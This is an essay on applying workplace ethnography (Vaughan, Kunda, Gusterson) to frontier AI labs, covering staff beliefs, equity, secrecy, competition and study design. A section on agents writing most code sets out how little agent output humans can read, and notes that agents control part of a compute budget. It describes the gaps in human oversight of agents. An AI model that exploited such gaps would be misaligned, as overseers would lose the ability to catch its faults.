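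The most distant method is to read what a company publishes. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) traces how OpenAI used words such as "ethics" and "safety" in its public articles and research between December 2015 and July 2025. Vaughan also worked from documents, but hers included internal memos and testimony from people who had made the decisions. If OpenAI's articles mention safety more often, the company's priorities may have changed, or it may have hired different writers.

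*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) surveyed people in the AI community about their working conditions, including 67 at Google DeepMind. The DeepMind respondents gave slightly fewer unfavourable answers than people at other employers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unlike Kunda's study of a single company, the survey allows a comparison between employers.

Interviews reveal more about what staff think. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with academics and staff at frontier companies about AI systems that could take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. All the company staff said their colleagues regularly discussed this and were encouraged to. At Livermore, by contrast, each scientist tended to think he was the only one who worried about the ethics of the work. People at an AI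 company may still talk less about whether they should build such systems than about how soon they could.

The academics were more sceptical, which one of them attributed to academic culture. Company staff said they had seen earlier objections to rapid progress turn out to be false, which is a good reason to discount similar objections now. But they also said that "deep believers" often leave academia for these companies, so some of the agreement within the companies probably reflects who joined.

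Employees can observe more than visiting interviewers can. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), the first author was the AI governance officer at the company under study and took part in preparatory conversations with its leaders, but also had a professional stake in the governance work succeeding. A second author with no ties to the company met weekly with the first and challenged claims that seemed too generous. The paper acknowledges that this arrangement did not remove the conflict of interest.

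In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) observed how several teams at an unnamed large technology company worked alongside an AI agent that acted on its own initiative. Twelve of the sixteen authors work at Google DeepMind, so at least one frontier developer employs people who see the value of watching colleagues at work. The researchers used the small negotiations between staff and the agent to propose research on how people can keep control of their work. An ethnographer interested in safety would want to watch the same kind of negotiation in the meetings where staff decide whether to release a model.

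## Where mission-driven AI labs differ from these workplaces

Mission-driven AI labs are companies that build frontier AI and say they exist to make the technology turn out well for humanity. Google DeepMind, for example, promises to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". The people who work at these labs differ from Kunda's engineers and Gusterson's designers. Many own shares in the company, think its product could do terrible harm, and supervise software agents that write most of the code. Some of these differences make the older books less useful as a guide to AI companies, but a few make them more useful.

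### Believing before arriving

Tech's managers taught engineers the company's culture after hiring them, and most Livermore designers came for the teamwork and the supercomputers. By contrast, people who join AI companies often arrive with a view of what AI will do to the world. Some picked it up in the AI safety community that Ahmed and colleagues described, and staff at frontier companies have told interviewers that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for these companies.

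In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions about what they expect from AI to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 percent of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

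If Anthropic taught its staff to think this way, it did so quickly. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* that the company tripled in size in a year, so at least two-thirds of its staff had been there for a year or less. If the respondents were typical, about 86 percent of these newcomers must expect a Nobel-level discovery, even assuming that every longer-serving employee does. We can't rule out fast training, since Kunda's bootcamp also reached engineers within months, but the figures fit Schein's view that a company's culture partly reflects who joins.

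The respondents may not have been typical. They made up less than half of the company's 3,000 people in 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

Daily use of the product could also produce the belief. Among Anthropic's staff, 59 percent say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of American adults who use AI at work. The two groups largely agree about what AI can do now, and people in both who expect AI to take over more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, the researchers think the groups have had different experiences of AI rather than different theories of the labour market. An engineer who has watched successive models get better at her own job has evidence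 for her optimism, whereas Tech's engineers had little comparable evidence for what they heard in company speeches.

Expecting powerful AI is also different from believing in a mission. An employee could expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still think that nobody should build such systems, or could have joined mainly to get rich. The survey weakens the idea that managers have to instil confidence in the technology, but it doesn't weaken Kunda's account of normative control, which concerns how people come to identify with a company and work themselves hard for it.

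Part of the belief at Anthropic is that its own product is dangerous. For *Notes on Anthropic*, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe spent many hours over a few months reading the company's papers, attending its events and talking to its technical staff. He thinks "the doom is sincere", because the warnings come from the top and people repeat them throughout the organisation. He interviewed an Anthropic researcher, Miles McCain, about the harm AI does by misleading people. Afterwards, McCain mentioned a former professor who believed that AI would dramatically improve the advice people get. When Manthorpe told him he should have said that in the interview, McCain replied, "That's not the Anthropic way."

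He may have been joking. If he wasn't, at least one employee knew that worry was the feeling to show in public. Gusterson's designers learned to be calm, so that finding does not carry over, as Sun's frightened researchers had already suggested. Kunda's idea of role distancing does carry over, but it may look different. Tech's engineers mocked a cheerful official account, while at Anthropic the person stepping back from the role might be the one who jokes that everything will be fine. A visitor could therefore mistake expressions of fear for independence when they are a sign of conformity.

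OpenAI seemed to Manthorpe to be a "pragmatic organisation with a mission", and Anthropic a mission that had needed a company. But he gives little basis for comparing their staff, because he illustrates the contrast with the two chief executives and the months of contact he describes were with Anthropic. A reader of his post replied that effective altruism matters more to Anthropic's ideology than the company admits. If so, an ethnographer would find part of Anthropic's culture outside its offices.

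Anthropic has also used what its staff believe as evidence about safety. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk by automating research. The model had done so well on most autonomy tests that they could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. One of the 16 never directly said the chance was below half, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report to make this clear.

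This strengthens McNamara's finding that a technical community relies on its shared judgement when tests stop being informative. It also makes Schein's point about recruitment more serious. If a company mostly attracts people who expect AI to improve fast, their answers may overstate what a model can do, which would at least err on the side of caution. But they also want the company to succeed, and many own part of it.

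### Shares, votes and salespeople

The weapons laboratories paid well, but Livermore's staff had no ownership stake in the weapons they worked on. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83. They rose 17 percent on the first day, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Fortune reported that they fell below the offer price within a week, and that by December 4 they were about 45 percent above it. On those figures, an engineer's 10,000 shares would have risen from $830,000 to about $1.2 million in fifteen days, whether or not she could sell them yet.

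Etzioni's distinction between control through pay and control through belief is hard to apply to an AI lab employee who owns shares in the company and believes in its mission. If she works until midnight before a release, she may be doing it for humanity, for the share price or for both, and she may not know which. Large shareholdings also make DeWitt's emphasis on people's interests more plausible at an AI company than it was at Livermore.

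In an October report on employment, Anthropic's economists suggest that technology companies should offer workers stock, according to the Guardian's account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). They argue that AI can hardly be good for workers who have no financial stake in it. But a stake also gives workers a reason not to delay a profitable model, so an ethnographer would need to know who holds shares, how many, and when they can sell them.

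Outside shareholders have almost no power over Anthropic. Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing this voting power. They lose it if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

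Investors in Anthropic can't use their votes to press the company as Congress and the White House pressed NASA. But they can sell their shares, and a falling share price would hurt the staff who decide when a model is ready. Production pressure could then come from colleagues worried about their savings, without any outsider giving an order.

The work is also becoming more commercial. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), Denain and Hutcheson of the research group Epoch AI counted the jobs that AI companies were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related roles had grown in a year from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's openings and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. Research roles made up only 12 percent of the openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

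A job advertisement shows what a company wants, but one listing may lead to ten hires or none. Still, if the companies filled these jobs, many of their newest employees would work in sales. Someone who joins to help a bank install Claude may never have read an essay about AI risk. An ethnographer could check whether AI companies expect their salespeople to believe in the mission or, like Tech's secretaries, only to do their jobs.

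Some workers may have looser ties to the lab. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings at xAI for people to work on human data, the examples and judgements that companies use to train models. Other companies also use many such workers but tend to outsource the work or hire less visibly. A study that covered only staff with a badge would miss these workers, just as French-Owen's essay left out OpenAI's contractors.

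Google DeepMind's advertisements contain little about selling, because Google's existing sales organisation sells the Gemini models. DeepMind's researchers may therefore meet fewer salespeople. Any commercial pressure on them probably comes through managers elsewhere in Google, so an observer who stayed in the laboratory could easily miss its source.

### Confidentiality and departures

A weapons designer who revealed secrets could go to prison, whereas an AI company relies on contracts, limits on which employees can see what, and the threat of a lawsuit. These measures are weaker in that a former employee can say a great deal without giving away a method. French-Owen published an account of OpenAI three weeks after he left, and it was more detailed than anything a Livermore designer could have told his wife about a project.

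Secrecy made it harder for the weapons scientists Gusterson studied to leave their jobs. At AI companies, rivals want to hire people who have worked on secret projects, so confidentiality is less likely to bind people to one employer for life. An engineer with doubts about OpenAI can move to Anthropic and go on doing similar work. Gusterson's account of how designers with doubts came to settle them in favour of the job therefore applies less well to AI labs.

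Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and he joined Anthropic the same month. Livermore's dissenters, such as King and DeWitt, had fewer places to take their skills.

Agreement inside a company is harder to interpret when employees can easily leave. If worried employees move to a competitor they trust more, those who remain will look united, as the engineers at DEC did to Schein. The competitor will look united too, because it has hired people who agree with it. An ethnographer who visited only one of the companies could easily attribute its unity to culture rather than to who had left or joined.

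People have also objected in groups. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

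Unlike the private doubters at Livermore, the anonymous signatories had found one another and agreed on a text, but they still didn't want their employer to know who they were. The letter and Leike's resignation are both more than two years old, and the companies have since grown and changed their rules, so neither is good evidence of how freely people talk now.

More recent impressions suggest that the companies differ in how open they are to reporters. Manthorpe says he spoke to more of Anthropic's technical staff in a few months than he had met in years through Google's official channels. Journalists could wander around Anthropic's developer conference and talk to researchers, while Meta once tried to get him to sign a confidentiality agreement at the door. He offers a mundane explanation, which is that Google has staff to deal with reporters and Anthropic may not.

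Openness at a conference is also weak evidence of openness in general. Manthorpe mentions that Anthropic sent copyright notices to get copies of the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, taken off the internet. METR has also had to work with heavy redactions. A company can encourage its researchers to talk about the end of the world while forbidding them to say how large the next training run is. An interviewer may therefore learn a lot about what researchers fear without finding out what they worked on that week.

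People at mission-driven AI labs talk openly about ethics, whereas people at Livermore rarely raised the subject. The structural secrecy Vaughan describes can still occur at these labs, because a safety result can fail to reach the person who approves a release even if everyone involved is frank.

### Several rivals and no single sponsor

Livermore and Los Alamos were bitter competitors, but they worked for one customer, the US government. When Congress stopped nuclear testing in 1992, both labs had to stop. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to companies, consumers and governments, so no single customer can stop all of them at once, but they can lose business to one another within months.

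AI labs compete on price as well as ability, and their rankings change quickly. Weapons designers also compared their warheads, but they didn't have to compete on price. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's new model scored 53 in September on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's last model above its cheaper Flash class, released more than seven months earlier, had scored 30. Google also halved the new model's prices at launch, which brought its cost per task to 60 percent of Astra's.

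Having several customers also gives a company some freedom that the weapons laboratories lacked. Livermore's director could not have refused to work with the only buyer of nuclear weapons. Denain and Hutcheson found that OpenAI and Anthropic were each advertising ten jobs in selling to governments. Manthorpe describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as having beliefs strong enough to make him walk away from the Pentagon.

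A lab that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse.

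If Google's score had risen steadily between its two models, six weeks would have been worth about four points, at a time when Google and OpenAI were level. This is a very rough estimate of how far the delay set Anthropic back, and it is too high, because progress comes in jumps and Anthropic delayed the start of training, not the sale of a finished model. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the safety benefit in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

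The announcement doesn't show that AI companies can resist the pressure that Vaughan found at NASA, because an organisation can gradually accept more risk and still make the occasional honest delay. NASA and Thiokol once held up a launch for two months because of engineers' concerns, but they went on accepting damaged seals. It would be more informative to know what happened when an employee well below Amodei asked to postpone something, and whether that person had to prove that the model was dangerous or colleagues had to prove that it was safe.

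On the same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested gauging ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

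A shared limit would reduce the penalty for caution, because rivals would have to stop at the same point. But OpenAI's limits would move, unlike the distance air traffic controllers keep between planes. Vaughan's history of the O-rings shows that a series of reasonable revisions can end in disaster. The measure is also disputed by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

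Barkett and colleagues wanted to check whether a company is responding to safety information or to its competitors, and these announcements show how hard that is to tell from outside. Two rivals called for restraint on the same day, eleven days after one of them had sold shares to the public. They may have been responding to the same risks, to each other, or to investors and politicians, and each would give safety as the reason in any of these cases.

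### Supervising work that nobody can read

Kunda, Traweek and Gusterson studied people who did technical work themselves. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the AI agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Zhou (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code going into the company's repository.

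AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code too, but the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) says that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, which measures who wrote the code rather than whether a person was involved. Together, the two figures suggest that the engineers are still there but have a different job.

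DeepMind has described the effect of all this in different ways. The October report found no significant speed-up in the lab's own progress on AI. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on November 29, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Two days earlier, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) had reported Kavukcuoglu's view that full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

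Perhaps things had changed in a month. Kavukcuoglu may also have been counting any help from AI, while the report measured the overall pace. An ethnographer who had spent that autumn in the lab could say what people there meant by the term, and whether they used it differently with outsiders.

Human attention is now the scarce resource at Anthropic. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that agents spend about 80 percent of an interactive session waiting for someone to answer them. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), one engineer complains that agents can't tell what is urgent, and compares them to children who report an unopened juice box with as much alarm as a bleeding finger. The essay also gives the company's estimates of how long an employee would need just to read what their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute.

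| Team | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30 percent |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65 percent |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108 percent |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060 percent |

The engineers' figure comes to more than six million words, more than one person could read in the 168 hours of a week, so no human will ever read most of what the agents write.

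Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy applies even more strongly to AI companies than to NASA, where the engineers at the bottom of the hierarchy had at least seen the damaged O-rings. Even the person closest to the work at an AI company may not have seen the warning. An agent could record a strange result on page 900 of a log, and people could miss it without anyone having hidden or ignored it.

The work is not necessarily out of control. Managers of people don't read everything their staff write, and much of an agent's output is routine. Zhou reports that engineers at Anthropic reversed or deleted code written by agents no more often than code written by humans. That is reassuring about ordinary bugs but less so about subtle faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the code.

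In 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people. According to the summary on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, some feared losing deeper technical skill or becoming less able to supervise Claude's work, and some said they collaborated less with colleagues. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that by 2026 the median employee was spending 20 percent more time in meetings than a year before. Both can be true if people now ask Claude the small questions they used to ask colleagues, and meet to settle the large ones.

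If those small exchanges are disappearing, newcomers may find it harder to pick up the kind of gossip that Traweek's physicists relied on, and a fieldworker will overhear less of it. A fieldworker can sit in on meetings more easily, but people speak more carefully in them.

An ethnographer would also find proportionally fewer beginners to follow. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 percent in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, though the number of junior staff probably still rose because the company was growing so fast. Hochstein points out that managers now want people with good judgement who can work alone, and that if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of seniors.

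AI agents now do much of the tedious work that apprentices used to do, so young engineers may lose the simple programming tasks that taught their seniors the trade. MacKenzie and Spinardi's worry about tacit knowledge therefore applies to AI labs too, and the career path Traweek describes is a weaker baseline for studying them.

A fieldworker would therefore have to watch how people manage agents. This "meta-work", as Wilmers and colleagues call it, includes building tools to see what the agents are doing. At Anthropic, some staff write performance reviews of agents, and others have one agent sort the other agents' requests. Anthropic now measures the kind of overhead that Forsythe's AI researchers did not count as work, but the measurements don't show which requests an engineer answers first late in the day or which she approves without looking.

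The agents' instructions deserve as much attention as Kunda gave to Tech's speeches and manuals. According to Zhou, employees had written about 8,500 guides for agents by 2026, up from a few hundred. An engineer who specifies when an agent should stop and ask for help sets a standard of acceptable risk. If she later relaxes that standard because the interruptions annoy her, a researcher could compare the old and new versions and see the kind of small departure that Vaughan had to reconstruct from NASA's charts.

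Agents have also begun to use computing time, the resource that Traweek's physicists fought over. At Google DeepMind, according to Faisal, agents control part of the lab's computing budget and decide which experiments to run with it for the next Gemini model. The lab has not said how large that part is. A researcher who fails to get computing time might have lost it to an agent, and she can't negotiate informally with the agent as she might with a colleague. She can still argue with whoever set the agent's budget, so an observer should find out who that was and what they considered.

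### Whether they are ordinary technology companies

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that these are ordinary technology companies with unusual rhetoric. They sell subscriptions, give discounts, pay their staff in shares and hire salespeople. French-Owen's seven-week sprint at OpenAI reminded him of a start-up programme. Founders of other technology companies have also kept control after selling shares, a parallel Fortune drew in its headline about Anthropic's voting structure. Tech's managers said that their company had higher purposes too.

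On this view the warnings are advertising, since a product that might transform the world must be worth buying. Even the studies Anthropic publishes about itself attract this suspicion. A report that AI agents have made staff far more productive is also good publicity for AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of the employment report, which came out about a month before the company sold its shares.

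The sceptic is right that mission-driven AI labs have much in common with other companies. Their sales jobs, shareholdings and long hours need no special theory, and Kunda's book is a better guide to them than anything written about doomsday. Reliance on AI agents isn't unique to these labs either, since any software company can buy the same tools. Qadri and colleagues watched staff at a large technology company adjust to an agent, and did not have to discuss the company's mission.

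The explanation that the warnings are advertising is weaker. Manthorpe replies that if they are a marketing tactic, the marketing team did not invent it. That doesn't settle whether the warnings are sincere, because Tech's official culture also came from the top. But advertising is a poor explanation for what people say when no customer is listening. Sun's researchers were gloomy off the record too, and some signatories of the 2024 letter signed anonymously.

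Sincere belief also doesn't guarantee unusual conduct. A company with frightened staff could release its models on the same schedule as one with cheerful staff if both respond to the same competitors. The sceptic would then be right about the company's conduct despite misjudging what its staff believe.

Google DeepMind would be a good place to study whether a mission changes how people work. Its researchers have their own mission but belong to a company that has sold advertising for decades, and they can presumably use many of the same tools as Google's other engineers. If both groups handle an awkward test result before a launch in the same way, the mission probably matters less than its believers think.

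## Getting access and designing a study of an AI lab

To learn how two groups at Google handle an awkward test result, a researcher has to be present, find someone who was, or obtain what people wrote at the time. Kunda, Traweek, Gusterson, McNamara and Vaughan each gathered evidence differently, and each method limited what they could claim. Most of these methods have some counterpart at an AI lab.

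### With the company's permission

Kunda worked inside Tech with the company's agreement, and it probably helped that his supervisor, Schein, knew the company well. He could watch an engineer praise the company in a meeting and hear him mock it at lunch, whereas an interviewer would have had to rely on the engineer's own account.

Researchers without such a connection have a hard time getting access. In *Institutional Obstacles to Ethnographic Observation in Engineering Industry*, Reed Stevens and Alexandra Vinson describe trying to follow newly hired engineers at work to find out what university had not taught them. Their team offered to sign any confidentiality agreement and to observe less if an engineer preferred. They first approached engineers directly. Eight agreed, but none of their employers did. The team then tried going to managers first, and confirmed three engineers across 39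 firms. The reasons firms gave for not taking part included trade secrets, a pending takeover and a lack of new staff. Twice a firm reported that the engineer had declined, and the researchers had no way to ask the engineer.

The subject of that study was about as harmless as any in workplace research. A request to watch people decide whether a model is safe to release would presumably alarm a company's lawyers more. Stevens and Vinson suspect that scientists admit ethnographers because both groups believe in basic research, while engineering firms see themselves almost entirely as businesses. AI labs combine research and business, so the researchers might welcome an ethnographer even if the legal department does not.

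Journalists do get into AI labs, but on the company's terms. In *What Is Claude?* (The New Yorker, February 2026), Gideon Lewis-Kraus describes visiting Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, where outsiders could enter only two of the company's ten floors. Guards stopped him whenever he strayed through the wrong doorway, and on his first visit someone escorted him to the bathroom.

Lewis-Kraus still saw some of the life there in the lunchroom, where a version of Claude was running a small shop from a fridge and employees amused themselves by trying to order medieval weapons and inventing discount codes. He could inspect the fridge, which at one point contained a bag of rotting potatoes. But the desks were on floors he couldn't enter, so he had to be told that almost every one had a tungsten cube from the shop on it.

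It hardly matters whether he was right about the cubes, but he would have had no better way to check a claim that engineers upstairs freely challenged unsafe releases. A chaperoned visit is good evidence of how a company receives visitors and what its staff will say to them, but it reveals little about how those staff make decisions.

An ethnographer negotiating with an AI lab might do better to ask to sit in on one weekly meeting for six months than to ask for a week-long tour. People can behave well for a week, and in six months she could hear someone raise a problem and find out what happened to it. She should also agree on publication terms with the lab before she starts. The company could reasonably check her draft for trade secrets and factual mistakes, but if it can veto her conclusions, readers will not know how much to trust a favourable one.

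### As part of the staff

Traweek spent years at SLAC, so she could compare what physicists said with whom they later promoted. A company is unlikely to arrange a visit long enough for a researcher to do this.

*TRUTH is Generated HERE* recounts the staff jokes that led McNamara to a better subject at Los Alamos. She was able to change subjects because she spent six years there. A visitor with an approved subject and a list of appointments could have heard the same jokes without being free to follow them up.

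The equivalent at an AI lab is to take a job, as Wu did when he became a paid intern at the diplomatic foundation. An employee can see drafts, attend meetings and read the messages in which people argue. But she may also receive shares, and her employer may have a say in what she publishes. It would help if a university paid her salary and she accepted no stock. She would also need a colleague outside the company to read her notes, because after a year inside she may no longer notice what an outsider would find odd.

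### From outside the fence

Gusterson had no clearance, so he could not watch anyone design a weapon. He told Caldicott that he had expected a very hard time as a foreigner asking about a top-secret laboratory, but that people accepted him. Besides joining in employees' social life, he recorded more than 100 life-history interviews with weapons scientists, according to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed*.

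Gusterson later called this approach polymorphous engagement, which means combining many kinds of contact and source, in several places and sometimes at a distance, when sustained observation on site is impossible. The anthropologist Robert Rubinstein, in *Methodological Challenges in the Ethnographic Study of Multilateral Peacekeeping*, quotes Gusterson's advice that people who study the powerful may have to abandon participant observation, "or at least subordinate" it to other methods.

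Because Gusterson lived outside the fence, he met people whom laboratory officials would never have put on a visitor's schedule, and he saw strains on employees' families that he would have missed if confined to the laboratory. Wives called themselves "science widows" in the months before a nuclear test, when their husbands were seldom home and couldn't say what they were doing.

Rubinstein thinks a researcher who gives up on ordinary fieldwork still faces the problems of getting in and winning trust. His example is his own study of a group of 54 United Nations military observers based in Cairo who patrolled the Sinai. He had met the mission's chief of staff at a conference, and he doubts the study could have gone ahead without support at that level. The head of the Cairo group then let him do his research informally but wouldn't let him ride in UN vehicles to the observation posts.

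Rubinstein could come and go freely in only one room at headquarters, a small bar. He sat there for four or five hours a day, four days a week, for six weeks. He couldn't offer anyone a coffee because the bar took only vouchers, which he wasn't allowed to buy. Some officers suspected that he was writing a bestseller and would sell the film rights. Others joked that he had come to see if they were still Neanderthals. He gradually got to know people through a shared interest in computers and guitars, and the group later dropped most of the restriction on travel in practice.

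A fieldworker could try something similar in San Francisco by renting a room in a house with AI researchers, going to their talks and parties, and reading the forums where the AI safety community argues. Sun learned much about researchers' motives from off-the-record conversations, some of them with friends. More fieldwork of this kind would show how people explain their work when no manager is listening and how they change their minds over a year or two, but not who spoke at a lab's release meetings.

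This route is also riskier for the people she meets. Gusterson's informants could talk about their childhoods and their faith without revealing a secret, but an engineer who describes an argument over a safety test may be breaking a contract. Changing the engineer's name in the book is unlikely to protect her if only six people attended the meeting she describes. A company could also use its own AI models to compare an anonymous quotation with years of internal messages. The fieldworker would have to tell people at a party that she is studying them, get their permission again before quoting them, and leave out some of her best material.

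### Through records that other people made

Vaughan's access came from the Rogers Commission, which had the power to demand documents and later deposited them in the National Archives. She could use more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the people interviewed never testified before the Commission. She also used the Freedom of Information Act to get the engineers' risk assessments for every launch.

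She calls her method historical ethnography. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she says that her study "really became an ethnography" when she went back into earlier decisions to reconstruct the culture around them.

For an earlier book about couples breaking up, Vaughan had sorted statements from interviews by topic on index cards. She tried sorting the NASA transcripts by topic too but gave up after a month, partly because it would have separated each remark from the story that gave it meaning. Instead she studied the decisions one at a time, in order. For each one, she worked out who had taken part, compared what they told investigators with what they had written at the time, and wrote it up before moving on. She often had to correct an earlier chapter when a later document showed that she had misunderstood a procedure.

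She put off interviewing the five most important NASA managers until 1992, six years into the project. She thought that in 1986 they would only have repeated what was already public, because she didn't yet know enough to ask anything new. The first interviews each lasted four to eight hours.

No public inquiry has opened an AI lab's files in this way. The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, so a researcher could request a company's letters to the government, but not its internal charts. Lawsuits are the nearest substitute. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI has put emails among the company's founders into the court record. But lawyers select documents to win a case, and a dispute about promises may reveal nothing about how engineers interpreted a test. Companies can also settle before witnesses testify in open court, as Anthropic did for $1.5 billion when authors sued it over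 pirated books.

AI labs publish many safety documents, including the frameworks that set out which model abilities require which precautions. These documents resemble the first volume of the Commission's report, a summary that other people had written for the public, more than they resemble Vaughan's archive. Vaughan began by treating that volume as raw data and later called this a mistake, because it had misled her on many points. A lab's risk report is good evidence of what the lab was willing to argue on the day it was published, but it mostly leaves out the debate that came before.

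A critical study based on public papers can still lead to better access later. Vaughan had studied NASA from what she calls a "safe distance", but after the Columbia investigators published their report in 2003, the agency asked for her advice on how to change. The request came seven years after her study, and only after a second disaster.

### Using an old case to ask questions

A researcher who has read these books will arrive at an AI lab with ideas about what she may find. Vaughan thinks this is unavoidable, and useful if the researcher compares the lab carefully with the organizations in the books.

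Vaughan explains in *Analogy, Cases, and Comparative Social Organization* how she came to compare unlike organisations on purpose. Her doctoral thesis examined a drugstore chain that defrauded Ohio's welfare department of more than half a million dollars by double billing. While revising it, she noticed that she had borrowed a term from the sociologist Robert Merton, who had tried to explain why some individuals break rules to reach goals that society encourages. She found that his theory also applied to companies, in some ways better than it did to individuals.

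She concluded that researchers could learn more by comparing similar events in different kinds of organisation than by studying one drugstore chain after another. A family, a police department and a space agency all have hierarchies, a division of labour and conflict, but they produce different kinds of evidence. A researcher studying a family can see how two people interpret each other's behaviour, while one studying a space agency can see how budgets and reporting lines affect what people know.

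Her procedure treats the choice of a case as a hypothesis. A researcher who studies an AI lab because it looks like another NASA is guessing that it is one, and may be wrong. They can use the old case to sort their notes under rough headings, but they have to explain the lab on its own terms before comparing the two. They then look as hard for differences as for similarities, because similarities mostly confirm what they already suspected, while a difference can show that the theory needs changing or that they picked the wrong case. Finally, they return to the old theory and ask how the new case changes it.

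A researcher could draw on the O-ring history to ask what an AI lab does when a model exceeds a safety limit. NASA's waivers left a signed record of each exception. An AI lab usually writes its own limits, so it can revise a limit instead of recording an exception. A researcher who looked only for waivers would find none and might conclude that the lab had kept to its standards. This also changes the theory a little, because an organisation that controls its own standard could drift a long way without ever departing from the current version.

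It also helps to study a place where the feared outcome did not happen. Vaughan (2024) describes her book on air traffic control as a "negative case", in which an organisation mostly gets things right. In an AI lab, that might be a team that delayed a release to stay within a safety limit.

### When the template supplies the answer

Vaughan's own research shows how easily a researcher can fit evidence to a template. When Challenger broke apart, she was writing a book about misconduct and wanted an example from an organisation not run for profit. She had earlier theorised that competition gives organisations a reason to break rules, their structure gives them opportunities, and weak regulation fails to deter them. News reports about NASA seemed to show a tight schedule, broken rules and a cover-up. She spent more than a year organising her evidence under the three parts of her theory before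 giving up the idea of misconduct.

She escaped because she had chosen a test that her theory could fail. She defined misconduct as breaking rules, so she looked up the rules. If she had just kept collecting signs of pressure and secrecy, she would have found plenty, but they would have fitted misconduct and honest mistake equally well.

A sceptic could say that Vaughan only partly abandoned her original explanation of the Challenger launch. Her final explanation also has three parts, and two of them cover much the same subjects as before. The culture of production still involves competition and scarce money, and structural secrecy still involves an organisation whose structure defeats its regulators. She also writes that when she assembled the evidence about the night before the launch, the causes she had found in earlier decisions were "perfectly reproduced" in it. That may be a discovery,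 or she may have seen those causes because she had spent six years learning to see them.

A researcher who follows a template can also miss questions it leaves out. Vaughan considered whether a macho culture had led NASA to take risks and decided it had not, because the agency delayed launches so often. She later acknowledged that almost no women appeared in the records, that she had mostly interviewed men, and that gender had therefore been invisible to her. Traweek, who studied a field with just as few women, made gender central to her book.

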